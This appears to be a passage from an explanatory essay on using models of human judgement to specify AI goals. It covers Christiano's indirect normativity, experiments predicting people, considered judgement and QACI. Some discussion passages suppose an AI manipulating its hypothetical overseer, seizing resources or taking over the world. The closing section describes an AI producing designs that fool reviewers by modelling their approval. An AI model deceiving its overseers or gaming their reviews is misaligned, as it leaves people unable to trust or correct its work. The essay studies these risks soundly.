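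People would find the first description far more plausible. The post, which came out of work with Christiano at OpenAI, proposes to use such judgements as the prior. In the simplest version, the system searches for written instructions for labelling pictures. People judge how plausible various instructions are, and how likely a label is for a given picture if the instructions are right. Since people can't judge every case, networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement. The system then searches for the instructions that maximize the logarithm of their plausibility plus the logarithms of the probabilities of the known labels under those instructions, which is the Bayesian calculation with a human prior. As the search reaches new kinds of instructions, people judge some of them and the networks train on those judgements.

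People then use the winning instructions to label some of the pictures in the second collection, and another network learns from those labels. This network's training data includes huskies on grass, so it doesn't have to extrapolate to them.

In Ada's office, this could help a learner whose records contain only reversible requests. A person might well guess that someone who approves cheap requests would hesitate over a cheap one that can't be undone. But the records couldn't be used to check this guess, and the programmer's own first guess about Ada was wrong. Human judgement supplies the missing information only to the extent that people understand the person they are judging.

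The method also needs its own human model, because its networks have to imitate people's judgements of plausibility. This is less circular than it looks, because the networks answer only questions like those people have just answered, which is the case the sample bound covers. The method doesn't require predicting how a person would behave in a new situation.

It is an open question whether the method would work on harder subjects, and the post presents it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching among possible long texts is difficult because there is no obvious way to improve a text in small numerical steps. The biggest problem the post raises with text is that some knowledge may not fit into words. It is hard to explain how to recognise a dog's breed by eye, and it might be much harder to explain what a network has learned about how proteins fold. The post therefore discusses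 replacing the text with a neural network in which notes explain what each part detects. But a network whose snow detector has the note "husky detector" would fit the training pictures just as well as one with the correct note, so people would have to notice that the note doesn't match the way the parts connect.

### What the calculation takes

A majority vote has to consult every surviving rule, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the number of rules. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) lists this as one of the method's two main disadvantages, the other being that it works only for finite classes. A computer can take a vote over 30,720 rules in a fraction of a second, but an exact vote or an exact Bayesian average over all networks of a useful size is infeasible. The guarantees about examples don't cover computing time, because the standard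 definition of learnability places no limit on it, as *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) points out.

For some large classes, the average over all the models is easy to compute. With one common prior, averaging over every possible rate of off days only requires adding a half to the number of off days and dividing by the number of answers plus one. This follows from a formula in Grünwald and Roos. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of universal prediction, proposed a much larger class that covers every process a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with short programs. No computer can calculate this class's mixture exactly, but Hutter quotes Solomonoff's view that it can still serve as a "gold standard" for judging other methods.

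A participant in the 2016 discussion about predicting planners would have preferred a guarantee that a system corrects any predictable bias to one that it follows a better predictor if the class contains one. Useful knowledge could then be spread over many predictors, without any single one having all of it. This could also leave fewer possibilities to consider. If a predictor can vary in *N* independent yes/no ways, there are 2^*N* versions of it but only *N* single corrections to make. With *N* = 30, that is over a billion versions and thirty corrections. The participant conceded that if the variations are this independent, a learner could probably search the 2^*N* versions efficiently anyway.

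The saving is almost entirely in computation, because giving all 2^30 versions equal weight adds at most 21 to the mixture's total log loss. A learner that tries one correction at a time can also miss corrections that help only in combination. Suppose another manager approves only requests that are both cheap and urgent or neither, and that all four combinations are equally common. Knowing just whether a request is cheap, or just whether it is urgent, doesn't help predict the answer, so the learner would find no reason to use either.

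## How well do learned models predict people?

The guarantees above hold for any source of answers, so we need experiments to find out whether real people are regular enough to predict from the data a learner can get. Choices between gambles are a good place to start, because a few numbers describe each gamble completely and researchers have proposed many theories of how people choose.

### Choices between gambles

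In 2019, hand-written theories still predicted people better than learned models did when data were scarce. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) used data from two public competitions to predict what proportion of people would choose one gamble over another. The larger competition had only 210 pairs of gambles. In the smaller one, standard machine-learning methods that received only the payoffs and probabilities all predicted less accurately than BEAST, a psychological theory. BEAST starts from each gamble's average payoff and adjusts it for four tendencies, such as assuming the worst outcome or avoiding immediate regret.

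Bourgin and colleagues then used BEAST as a prior. They generated about 100,000 new pairs of gambles and trained a neural network to reproduce BEAST's predictions for them, then trained it a little further on the real choices (fine-tuning). As in Syed's experiments, the network started from a rough theory and was then corrected using human data. The fine-tuned network beat the previous best on both competitions. Starting from BEAST still reduced error on a much larger set of over 240,000 judgements.

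Two years later, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, measured what a broader class gains as data grow. They collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over thirty times as many as the largest earlier set, then trained models on about 9,000 pairs and tested them on the rest. Their narrowest learned class was expected utility, in which people multiply what each payoff is worth to them by its probability and add up the results. With a neural network learning what each payoff is worth, this class predicted the majority's choice for 81.4 per cent of pairs. Prospect theory, which also lets people distort the probabilities, reached 82.3 per cent. A broader class allowed any way of valuing a gamble from its own payoffs and probabilities, and reduced error further. The broadest class reached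 84.8 per cent. It allowed any function of both gambles, so one gamble could change how people valued the other.

The best class depended on the amount of data. With as few pairs as earlier experiments had used, BEAST beat everything else. With a quarter of the new data, the learned version of expected utility beat every hand-written version. With all the data, the unconstrained network beat BEAST too. This fits the trade-off between rough and accurate models described in the previous section.

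Using the broad class as a guide, Peterson and colleagues then looked at where the simpler theories failed and wrote a narrower class by hand. It has two ways of valuing payoffs and two ways of weighing probabilities, and networks set the blend for each pair. This class reached 84.2 per cent, just below the unconstrained network, and needed less data.

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared the dataset with others and found that its participants were unusually close to indifferent when one gamble was plainly better than the other. They attributed this to extra noise in the decisions. Peterson's narrower class has a separate component for some of these pairs, a fixed probability of picking the worse gamble, which may describe these online participants more than people in general.

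### One model for many experiments

A model of gambling choices doesn't help predict how someone learns or remembers. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover many kinds of experiment with one model, called Centaur. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. They kept Llama's own weights fixed and trained roughly 100 million new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. That is still about ten new weights for every choice in the data, so the worst-case sample bounds give no guarantee of accuracy. Any success Centaur has comes from regularities in human behaviour and from what Llama had already learned from text.

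The main test used participants whose data were not used to train Centaur. Centaur's average log loss was 0.44 per response, against 0.56 for a collection of cognitive models, each written for a particular kind of experiment. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 0.64 to what the participant actually did, while the cognitive models gave about 0.57. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments compared. Llama without fine-tuning on these experiments had a log loss of 0.58, almost matching the cognitive models.

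The comparison favours Centaur somewhat, because each cognitive model had a single set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could read everything a participant had done earlier in the session and adjust to that person. Binz and colleagues did fit cognitive models to each participant separately in a smaller case study, where people chose between two products on the basis of four expert ratings. They improved a simple rule by looking at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. The new rule balanced two familiar habits, counting the favourable ratings and trusting the best expert, and it fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. The researchers scored the rule partly on choices they had already inspected, so the match is weaker evidence than a test on new people would be.

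Centaur also had to predict people in unfamiliar experiments:

| New experiment | Log loss of Centaur | Log loss of Llama | Log loss of a cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task about spaceships, retold with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options, after training on similar tasks with two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

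Guessing evenly among the three options in the second experiment would give a loss of about 1.10, so the cognitive model, which was fitted to the two-option version, had learned little that carried over. A smaller version of Centaur, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, predicted people well in experiments close to its training data but less accurately in new experiments.

Critics have disputed what these results show about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, proposes no mechanism, and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not people had produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching people's outputs doesn't show that a system works as people do, and that Centaur's creators assume it does without defending the assumption. Centaur's creators don't appear to have published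 a reply to either paper. Their original paper reports that Centaur predicted human strategies in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but an artificial agent's with only 35 per cent. This doesn't answer the objection in *Not Even Wrong*, because someone could train the same system on the agent's choices.

The objections matter less for a human-prediction approach than for psychology, because a human model as defined here only has to return the right probabilities. They matter more when the system is used in a situation unlike any in its data. There, a correct mechanism would be a stronger reason to trust the system than a good record on other tasks.

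### What assistant training does to prediction

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to follow instructions, reason correctly or handle images, which turns it into the sort of assistant most people use. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares how well the two versions predict people. The paper introduces a larger collection, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, and tests three families of open models on participants held out from it.

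The base model did better in nearly every direct comparison. On average, models trained to follow instructions did worse by 0.11 standard deviations, reasoning models by 0.14 and vision models by 0.07. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family the disadvantage from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

After post-training, the models' most likely answers matched people's less often. Overconfidence alone would not cause this, so post-training had also changed which answers the models favoured. Predictions worsened most in experiments on language and reasoning. The paper suggests that base models learn people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

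Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur was post-trained to predict what people did, and its predictions improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10) on Psych-201 tasks that were new to it. The most capable assistant may therefore not be the best human model.

### Predicting the average and predicting the person

A model that predicts a group well may not predict its individual members well, and vice versa. Suppose 70 of 100 managers would approve a request. A model that gives every manager a 0.7 chance of approving matches the group's approval rate exactly but doesn't distinguish the managers who would approve from those who wouldn't. A model that always answers "approve" is right about 70 of the managers but wrongly predicts that the group is unanimous.

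For gambles, the difference may be fairly small. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) used language models to sort the reasons people gave for risky choices, and found that the reasons depended mainly on the gambles and less on who was choosing. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted their narrower class to individual participants, its mean squared error was 0.058, against 0.063 for the best hand-written form of prospect theory. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.24 and 0.25 in a predicted probability, so the improvement was slight.

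Giving a model a few facts about a person seems to improve its predictions very little. The 2026 study by Binz and colleagues added participants' age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results to the prompt where they were available. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, and it was just as small in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter. But most responses came after others by the same participant in the same transcript, so the model may already have had much of the useful information these facts would add.

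Much richer information about people does help predict them, at least their opinions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults to match the country's mix of ages, races, regions, education and party loyalties. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test, games and experiments.

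In the current version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 received information about one participant and predicted that person's answers. The researchers withheld the answers to be predicted and removed survey questions that overlapped too closely with other questions or with the interview.

| What the model predicted | Same typical answer for everyone | From demographics | From interview and surveys | The person, two weeks later |
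|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers: share correct | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Five personality traits, scored 1 to 5: average error | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Choices in economic games, scaled 0 to 1: average error | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than giving everyone the sample's most common survey answer. Predictions from the interview and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. Fine-tuning a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers raised its accuracy from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent. This is the study's strongest evidence for learning about people in general before learning about one person.

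When the model predicted from the two-hour interview alone, removing a random 80 per cent of the transcript lowered its accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Some of its success came from looking up answers, since the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten. They gave a looser basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

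Park and colleagues also repeated a test by Peng and colleagues of whether a simulation resembles its subject or just a generic respondent. The simulation based on demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the actual person 61 per cent of the time. The simulation based on the interview and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent of the time.

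In economic games, where people decided how much money to share or whether to cooperate with someone who might not, none of the prompted simulations predicted choices clearly better than the sample average did. Adding the interview and surveys made the simulations slightly worse at telling generous people from selfish ones. The simulated players also stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money. Fine-tuning reduced the average error to 0.24, but mostly by giving nearly everyone the same answer. A constant guess can beat the sample average on this measure because the median, not the mean, minimises average absolute error. A two-hour interview about someone's life, combined with their survey answers, therefore helped considerably in predicting what they would tell a pollster but hardly at all in predicting what they would do with money at stake.

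### How consistent are people?

No model can perfectly predict a person who doesn't always answer the same question the same way. If Ada follows her rule 95 per cent of the time, even a model that assigns exactly that probability to her following it will be wrong about one answer in twenty, and its average log loss will be about 0.2. For the same reason, we can't assume that a better model could remove all of Centaur's loss of 0.44.

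A good model can predict a person's answers more accurately than two rounds of that person's answers agree, although researchers often treat this agreement as the ceiling. If Ada's lapses are independent, her answers in two rounds agree only 90.5 per cent of the time, because she may lapse in either round. A model that always gives the rule's answer is right 95 per cent of the time. So the 79.5 per cent in the table is a useful benchmark but not a limit, and the 72.8 per cent beside it may be further from the best possible score than it looks.

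The simulations seem to miss a substantial part of what lasts in people's opinions. On survey questions with ordered answers, the correlation between the simulations and the participants was 0.64, close to the 0.76 between participants' own two rounds. It rose to 0.74 after Park and colleagues corrected for unreliability in both the people and the simulations. A simulation that captured every stable difference between people would score about 1 on the corrected measure.

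### When individual accuracy distorts the group

Better prediction of individuals also made the simulated group more realistic, though it was still more uniform than the real group and more neatly divided into left and right. When Park and colleagues used demographics alone, the spread of simulated survey answers was 70 per cent of the real spread, and using the interview and surveys raised it to 87 per cent. The average correlation between simulated people's attitudes and their ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the real participants.

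The results of the five psychology experiments were similarly mixed. Simulations ranked the effects well, with correlations above 0.9 between simulated and real effect sizes, although five experiments are too few to conclude much from this. But the median simulated effect was 8.2 times too large with demographics alone, and 4.9 times too large with the interview and surveys. In one experiment, people showed almost no effect, while the demographic simulation produced a clear one.

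### Predicting what people write

Models are much worse at predicting open-ended responses than survey answers or choices in games, which come from a short list. Most of what an overseer might say to an AI is open-ended. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) collected 216,000 comments, reviews, emails and chat messages from about 26,000 people. For most of the data, a language model summarised up to 20 of each person's earlier responses as a profile, and the system had to write that person's response to something new.

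A model fine-tuned to reproduce what people wrote did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. It copied people's tone well but often took the opposite side. Training a model to predict text rewards it for every word, and the words that carry someone's opinion may be a small part of a comment. Rewarding a whole response for resembling the real one gives the model no clear signal about what to fix, because a response with the right emotion and the wrong stance can earn the same score as one with the right stance and the wrong emotion.

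HumanLM therefore trains on six aspects of a response separately: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and manner of communication. The model writes a short description of one aspect, such as "disagrees with the policy", and a second language model compares several attempts and scores how consistent each is with what the person wrote. HumanLM also gets a score for complete responses. At test time, it reasons about these aspects before writing a response.

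A different language model scored the results out of 100. The average was 6.5 for the model trained to reproduce text, 9.5 for the untrained model, 10.4 for the better of two versions rewarded only for whole responses, and 13.2 for HumanLM. HumanLM's method clearly helps, but all the scores are very low. All the versions started from a model with only 8 billion parameters, so a larger one might do considerably better.

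Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to reply to a Reddit post and compare their own reply with three simulated ones. HumanLM's reply was the most similar for 41.4 per cent of them, against about a third by chance, and its average similarity was 6.5 out of 10. The paper gives two different figures, 55.9 and 68.6 per cent, for the share who found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to theirs. Wu and colleagues did not measure how closely people would have matched their own replies on a second attempt, so nobody can tell how much of the shortfall a better model could remove.

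### What would a goal need?

Some goals would require predictions only about a group. For instance, a designer could have a system do whatever most people would approve of. Errors about individuals would then matter only if they didn't cancel out, and the exaggerated agreement in Park's simulations doesn't cancel out.

Predicting one overseer's approval is the task closest to what the surveys tested, and in some ways it is easier than what Park and colleagues attempted. An overseer such as Christiano's Hugh could answer thousands of questions over several years, far more than fit into two hours. But Hugh's opinion matters most for actions he has never considered, and the surveys asked about familiar subjects such as religion, work and family. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model estimates small probabilities, such as the chance that the bridge will collapse, because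 a model could get all of them wrong and still score almost as well on a survey.

An imitator must predict actions as well as opinions, including in situations that its own earlier actions have shaped. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way in a few experiments by feeding its choices back to it. In one game it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and in another it reproduced the range of learning strategies found among participants. Both results concern the whole group of participants in a short game, so they don't show that Centaur could stand in for one person through a week of work.

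None of these experiments tested whether a model can predict what people conclude after long deliberation. People chose a gamble, ticked a box or wrote a comment, and the whole session in the HumanLM study, including the comparisons, took 32 minutes on average. Taylor's argument that people become harder to predict the longer they think remains largely untested. To predict long deliberation, a model may need to reason well enough to follow a person through a hard problem and still make that person's mistakes, and current training makes these abilities hard to combine.

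Researchers could test a modest version by having a model predict where people's views will stand after a month of study, then recording those views when the month ends. Measuring the highest accuracy a model could reach would be harder, because a person can answer a survey twice, but someone who has thought about a question for a month can't start again without remembering the first attempt.

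## How can a goal refer to a human model that nobody has written down?

People can refer to things they have never identified. "The oldest living person in Norway" refers to a particular person even if no one has checked the records. Ada's programmer can likewise give a system the goal of approving a request exactly when the first of the 30,720 listed rules that fits every answer in Ada's file would approve it. The goal specifies a model class (the list), a data set (the file) and a selection rule (take the first one that fits). These three determine a single model before anyone runs the search, and the programmer never has to learn which one it is.

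Such a goal can be precise and still be wrong. If Ada's file contains only reversible requests, "cheap or urgent" fits it as well as her actual rule does, and the goal refers to whichever rule comes first on the list. A learner could correct the mistake after seeing her reject an irreversible request, but the goal would stay the same because it is defined only by the file.

### Christiano's definition

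Christiano's 2012 formalization of indirect normativity treats a whole person this way. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, the post that announced it, he argued that researchers facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding it, and leave what philosophy they can to someone with more time. The definition supplies that someone in four steps:

1. Record what reaches a particular person and what the person does in response. The record can include brain scans.
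2. Define H as the simplest model consistent with the record. (This selection rule has hazards, which Christiano had described the year before.)
3. Define a hypothetical environment in which H can use T, a computer with unlimited speed and memory, for as long as H likes.
4. Define U as the number that H finally outputs. The AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

People only have to carry out the first step. The others are mathematical definitions, and T is not especially hard to define. A formal description of the programming language Python, running with unlimited memory, would be enough.

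A utility function normally takes a description of the world and returns a score, but Christiano's U takes no input. It is just a number, like the number of primes below a million. The AI can influence U only because the hypothetical person has an unlimited computer. That person can simulate possible worlds, find the ones that contain the AI, see what the AI does there, and choose the output based on that. The person can therefore steer the AI in detail, for instance by returning a high number only if the AI replaces itself with a different kind of system.

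One commenter on the post worried that the AI could in turn influence the hypothetical person. It might behave so that the person, foreseeing its behaviour, settles on something easy to maximise. Another commenter replied that the person can refuse to simulate the AI until it is safe to do so, and has to be just as careful about every other dangerous program that an unlimited computer could run. This is a fair answer, but it makes the result depend on how careful the person is.

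### Acting on a number that nobody can compute

A real AI could not run this deliberation, so it would have to pursue U without knowing what U is. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U with the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. The comparison is encouraging because mathematicians can estimate that number with a very small relative error, even though they will never count the primes. By the prime number theorem, about one in 9 × 10^29 of the numbers below that limit is prime.

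There is no such theorem about what people would conclude, but people have some well-founded beliefs about it. Most of us are very confident that the hypothetical person wouldn't favour torture. Christiano argued that an AI able to follow any reasoning people can follow would reach the same belief, and so would avoid whatever people expect U to count as bad.

In a later discussion with Christiano, someone who thought the approach worth exploring raised a subtler difficulty. If exact predictions of a very long deliberation are infeasible, the AI must use approximate ones, and it is hard to define a valid approximation without first specifying the goal in some other way. Christiano replied that the AI doesn't need a separate standard for approximations. It should take the action with the highest expected U, given its uncertainty about U:

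expected U of action *a* = *w*₁ × U₁(*a*) + *w*₂ × U₂(*a*) + …

Here *w*₁ is the probability that the first candidate account of U is right, and U₁(*a*) is the value of U under that account if the AI takes action *a*.

Suppose an AI must decide what to do with some old records in Ada's office, and its goal is whatever Ada would conclude after centuries of thought. It has two candidate models of her. Under the first, which has a probability of 0.6, she would conclude that the records are worthless, and under the second, that they are irreplaceable.

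| Action | U if the first model is right | U if the second model is right | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shred the records | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| Pay to store them permanently | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Store them for one more year | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

An AI that acted on the more likely model alone would shred the records. An AI using the formula would store them for another year, and would do the same for any probability of the first model between about 14 and 90 per cent. At 95 per cent, it would shred them. The AI can therefore act well on a very rough idea of what Ada would conclude, as long as it has a cautious option and its probabilities aren't badly wrong.

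On Arbital, Christiano applies the idea directly to actions, defining U′(*a*) as how good he would judge the action *a* to be after idealized reflection. The person reflecting then also decides how to weigh an action's consequences, which decision theorists still dispute, so the programmers don't have to settle that in advance. He adds that the reflection only needs to be as wise as the AI. If the AI can foresee neither a good consequence of an action nor people's approval, that consequence can't affect its choice, however wise the reflection is.

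Christiano's reply gives "approximate" a clear meaning, but it doesn't make the AI's probabilities accurate. The AI may be unsure which model of Ada is right, and her answers to ordinary requests can help with that. It may also be unsure what a given model would conclude after centuries, which is a mathematical question about a very long computation. Ada's answers don't settle that question, and nobody will ever see the true conclusion and correct the AI. The learning guarantees for mixtures don't apply to this second kind of uncertainty, because they assume that the AI observes the outcome of each prediction.

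A participant in the 2012 discussion showed that an AI might learn very little from the definition. Suppose someone replaces the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short string that is easy to compute from the data but infeasible to reverse. The definition now begins with a brute-force search for data that match the hash. U is unchanged, and people who know where the hash came from still expect it to disfavour torture. But an AI that has only the definition can't work this out, even if it reasons as well as people do.

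Christiano answered that the AI could notice that people are good at predicting one another, and then borrow their methods or simply ask them. His critic doubted that an early AI would have enough computing power to form a usable model of a person. The critic also couldn't see what the AI would ask, since nobody knows how to define a word like "torture" formally. The second doubt looks weaker today, because language models handle such words without formal definitions and predict many human judgements moderately well. The AI would still have to recognise that a long formal expression is about a person like those it knows from conversation. Christiano had required roughly this, that the AI realize what is going on in the definition.

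Other participants worried about what the AI would do before it understood much about U. It might conclude that computing U takes as much hardware as it can get, and use up the world to build that hardware. One of them replied that an AI clever enough to see why taking over the world would serve its goal could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything, and was more worried that an AI with realistic computing power wouldn't manage to do anything.

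### Centuries with an unlimited computer

The record from step 1 covers a person in ordinary surroundings for a limited time, but U depends on what the person would do over a very long time with a computer that couldn't exist. One participant compared this to kidnapping people, shutting them in a box and telling them to spend the rest of their lives on one moral question. After ten years they might be resentful or mentally ill, and might give a wrong answer out of spite.

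Christiano replied that the hypothetical person would probably first create very pleasant surroundings and then a community of colleagues, perhaps by simulating worlds like Earth. Others thought this was too much to ask of one person, who would also have to keep everyone's values from drifting. The person might also put the question off forever, since an unlimited computer offers endless distractions. Small early choices about the environment could greatly change who the person became.

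Christiano pointed out that the person would soon work out that the situation was hypothetical, since no real computer is infinitely fast. He expected that, in that position, he would change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter morally. A related worry was that human values may be partly selfish, in which case the hypothetical people could direct the AI to benefit themselves instead of the living people who built it.

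Some choices about how to model a human look technical but are moral. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses the example of whether to include hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but the capacity to go hungry may be part of what makes people sympathise with others. Deciding how long the deliberation lasts is also a moral choice.

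These choices would matter much less if nearly every reasonable starting point led to the same conclusion. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares such a conclusion to a bright beacon visible from the top of any lower hill, but says such convergence is too uncertain to bet the future on. Christiano wanted reflection to continue until it had converged adequately, but different people, or the same person in different environments, might still converge on different things.

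Making the environment favourable also conflicts with making H accurate in it. Extra centuries and computing power are meant to improve the person's judgement, but they also make the situation less like those in the recording. Two models can match a person perfectly throughout the recording and diverge completely after a subjective century, and step 2 chooses between them by simplicity alone.

### Predictions that someone can check

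Imitation and approval prediction make much less use of a model that exists only by definition. An imitator has to act now, so it needs usable predictions about its current situation. Knowing that some unidentified program would imitate the person perfectly doesn't help. But the imitator needs predictions only for situations that actually arise, and people can check many of those predictions.

The formula above also describes approval prediction, because Arthur, the chess-playing agent in Christiano's earlier example, acts on an expected value under uncertainty. But Hugh's occasional ratings can correct the weights.

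One advantage of a definition like U is that an AI can make better guesses about the same U as its reasoning improves, without anyone revising the goal. An imitator, by contrast, only becomes more like the person it imitates as its predictions improve.

### Considered judgement

In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano tries to get the benefits of very long deliberation from sessions short enough for a person to complete. In each session, the person has a few days to answer one question and can think, write programs, run experiments or talk to friends. The person can also consult a function called J, which immediately answers any other question.

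Let R(J) be the function that returns the person's answers when they can consult J. R(J) should be at least as good as J, since the person can always copy J's answer. If R(J) and J are the same function, thinking for another few days wouldn't change the answers, and Christiano calls J the person's considered judgement. A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided J's answers can be random.

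To see how much this could achieve, suppose the question is whether White can win from some position in chess. The person lists White's possible moves and asks J whether each one leads to a win. If any does, the answer is yes. In a position that is already checkmate, the person can answer without J. If J is right about every position one move further on, the person is right about this one, and working back from the end of the game makes every answer correct. Someone who plays badly could thus give perfect answers in a few minutes each. (Games that can go round in circles need extra care, because a loop of positions could consistently get the wrong value.)

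Christiano then replaces J with a very good predictor, which reads a log of earlier questions and the person's answers and predicts what the person would write next. The machine uses the prediction 99 per cent of the time. In the other 1 per cent, it also sets the person a training question and adds the answer to the log. If the predictions are perfect, J and R(J) are the same. At this rate, a person who takes three days over each answer could support about 33 questions a day, and Christiano expects similar tricks to reduce the work further.

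His first version failed because it used random files as the training questions. Nearly all random files are meaningless, so a predictor could be right about 99.999 per cent of them and wrong about every question anyone wants to ask. Also, someone who flipped 100,000 coins and found that they spelled out a sensible question about scientific method would suspect that something strange was going on, and might answer differently.

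The second version also trains the predictor to forecast which questions will come up, then draws the training questions from those forecasts. If the forecasts are good, the person practises on the same mix of questions as the machine has to answer. The sample bound for Ada's rules required this condition, and Christiano's 2012 definition has no equivalent. Each prediction covers a few days of work that the person might really do, rather than a century of thought.

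Errors can still spread, because each answer may draw on many others. Christiano imagines a file V that leads anyone who reads it to answer their own question with V. If J always returned V, it would meet the definition of considered judgement but be useless. He thinks such an extreme case is unlikely, but warns that a brute-force search for the best answer may find one that is very persuasive and wrong. His remedy is to have the person ask J about possible mistakes at every step and repeat the checks in different ways. This works if the checks remove errors faster than they add new ones. He believes they do, but doesn't prove it.

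The person must also be capable enough to use J well. Christiano thinks that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would be no better than the child's first reaction. He thinks there is a good chance that adults with a few days are capable enough, because they know to ask how they should approach a question. That seems plausible for mathematics and chess, where a person can split a problem into parts and check the results, but much less clear for moral questions.

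The scheme also needs a far better predictor than experiments on real people have produced. The answers it must predict are open-ended files, and even HumanLM predicted open-ended writing poorly.

### QACI

The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake later proposed a formal scheme called question-answer counterfactual intervals, or QACI. The AI begins by sending its user a large file of random text. The user opens it, thinks for a day and sends back an answer. From then on, the AI's goal depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained a question instead.

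The first hypothetical question might ask for a formal statement of human values. The hypothetical answer then becomes the next question, so each session can improve on the last. This continues until an answer begins with a fixed phrase meaning that the work is finished, followed by the final formal statement. Like considered judgement, this process builds a long deliberation out of short sessions, but here the real user may take part in only one of them.

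QACI doesn't define a separate human model. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* starts from a class of possible universes, each given by a computation, and gives simpler ones more weight. The definition locates the user's file in such a universe by considering pairs of programs. The first program splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the second puts the world back together with a different file in it. A pair gets more weight if its programs are simple and fast, and if the altered world shares most of its past with the original one.

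A similar search looks for the user's answer in the future of the altered world. The definition then treats that answer as a formula for scoring the AI's possible actions and combines the scores from all the candidate universes and locations. As in Christiano's reply about approximations, the AI looks for an action with a high expected score without computing the combined score itself.

The definition refers to a person in the world rather than a model of a brain. The user already has a body, an office and a normal day, so nobody has to decide whether to include hunger. But the user's real file contains random text, so a user who finds a sensible question there can infer, like the person with the coins, that the situation is hypothetical. Christiano's remedy was to train on many realistic questions, whereas the basic version of QACI has only one real session. Leake has suggested using many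 sessions, which would help if some of them contained real questions.

The definition may also fail to find the right file. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* says that a program for extracting the file would return garbage in the great majority of other worlds. The hope is that it would succeed often enough for the correct answers to outweigh the noise. Nobody can test this by running the definition, which would take far too much computation.

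Leake's organisation, Orthogonal, divides the problem into two parts. Researchers first write a fully mathematical goal that would lead to good actions if an oracle with unlimited computing power pursued it. They then design an AI with limited computing power that pursues the goal well enough. Leake prefers mathematics to human concepts because an AI's concepts may change as it learns, whereas a formula keeps its meaning. QACI addresses only the first part. A limited AI may not be able to work out which actions would best achieve even a perfectly precise goal, so the objection about hashed data concerns the second part.

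### Checking a system that models its judges

A system built on any of these proposals needs to know a lot about how people judge things. Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that this knowledge makes the system harder to check. They imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. People test it on invented cities, and its designs look good and come with sensible arguments and figures. A good-looking design is probably a good one if the AI knows about transport but not about people. But if the AI also has a model of what people approve of, the design may appeal to them without being good.

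Suppose, for illustration, that half of an AI's designs are good and reviewers pass 90 per cent of the good ones. If the AI has no model of the reviewers, they might pass 5 per cent of its bad designs, and a design that passes is then 95 per cent likely to be good. If the AI has learned what appeals to them, they might pass 80 per cent of its bad designs, and a design that passes is only 53 per cent likely to be good, barely more than the 50 per cent before review. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which measures knowledge less well once students have studied past papers instead of the subject.

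Avoiding human models would reduce this problem without removing it. When reviewers reject a design, developers change the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a system that happens to fool the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when people review a design, whereas an AI with a model of the reviewers can consult that model at every step of its search.

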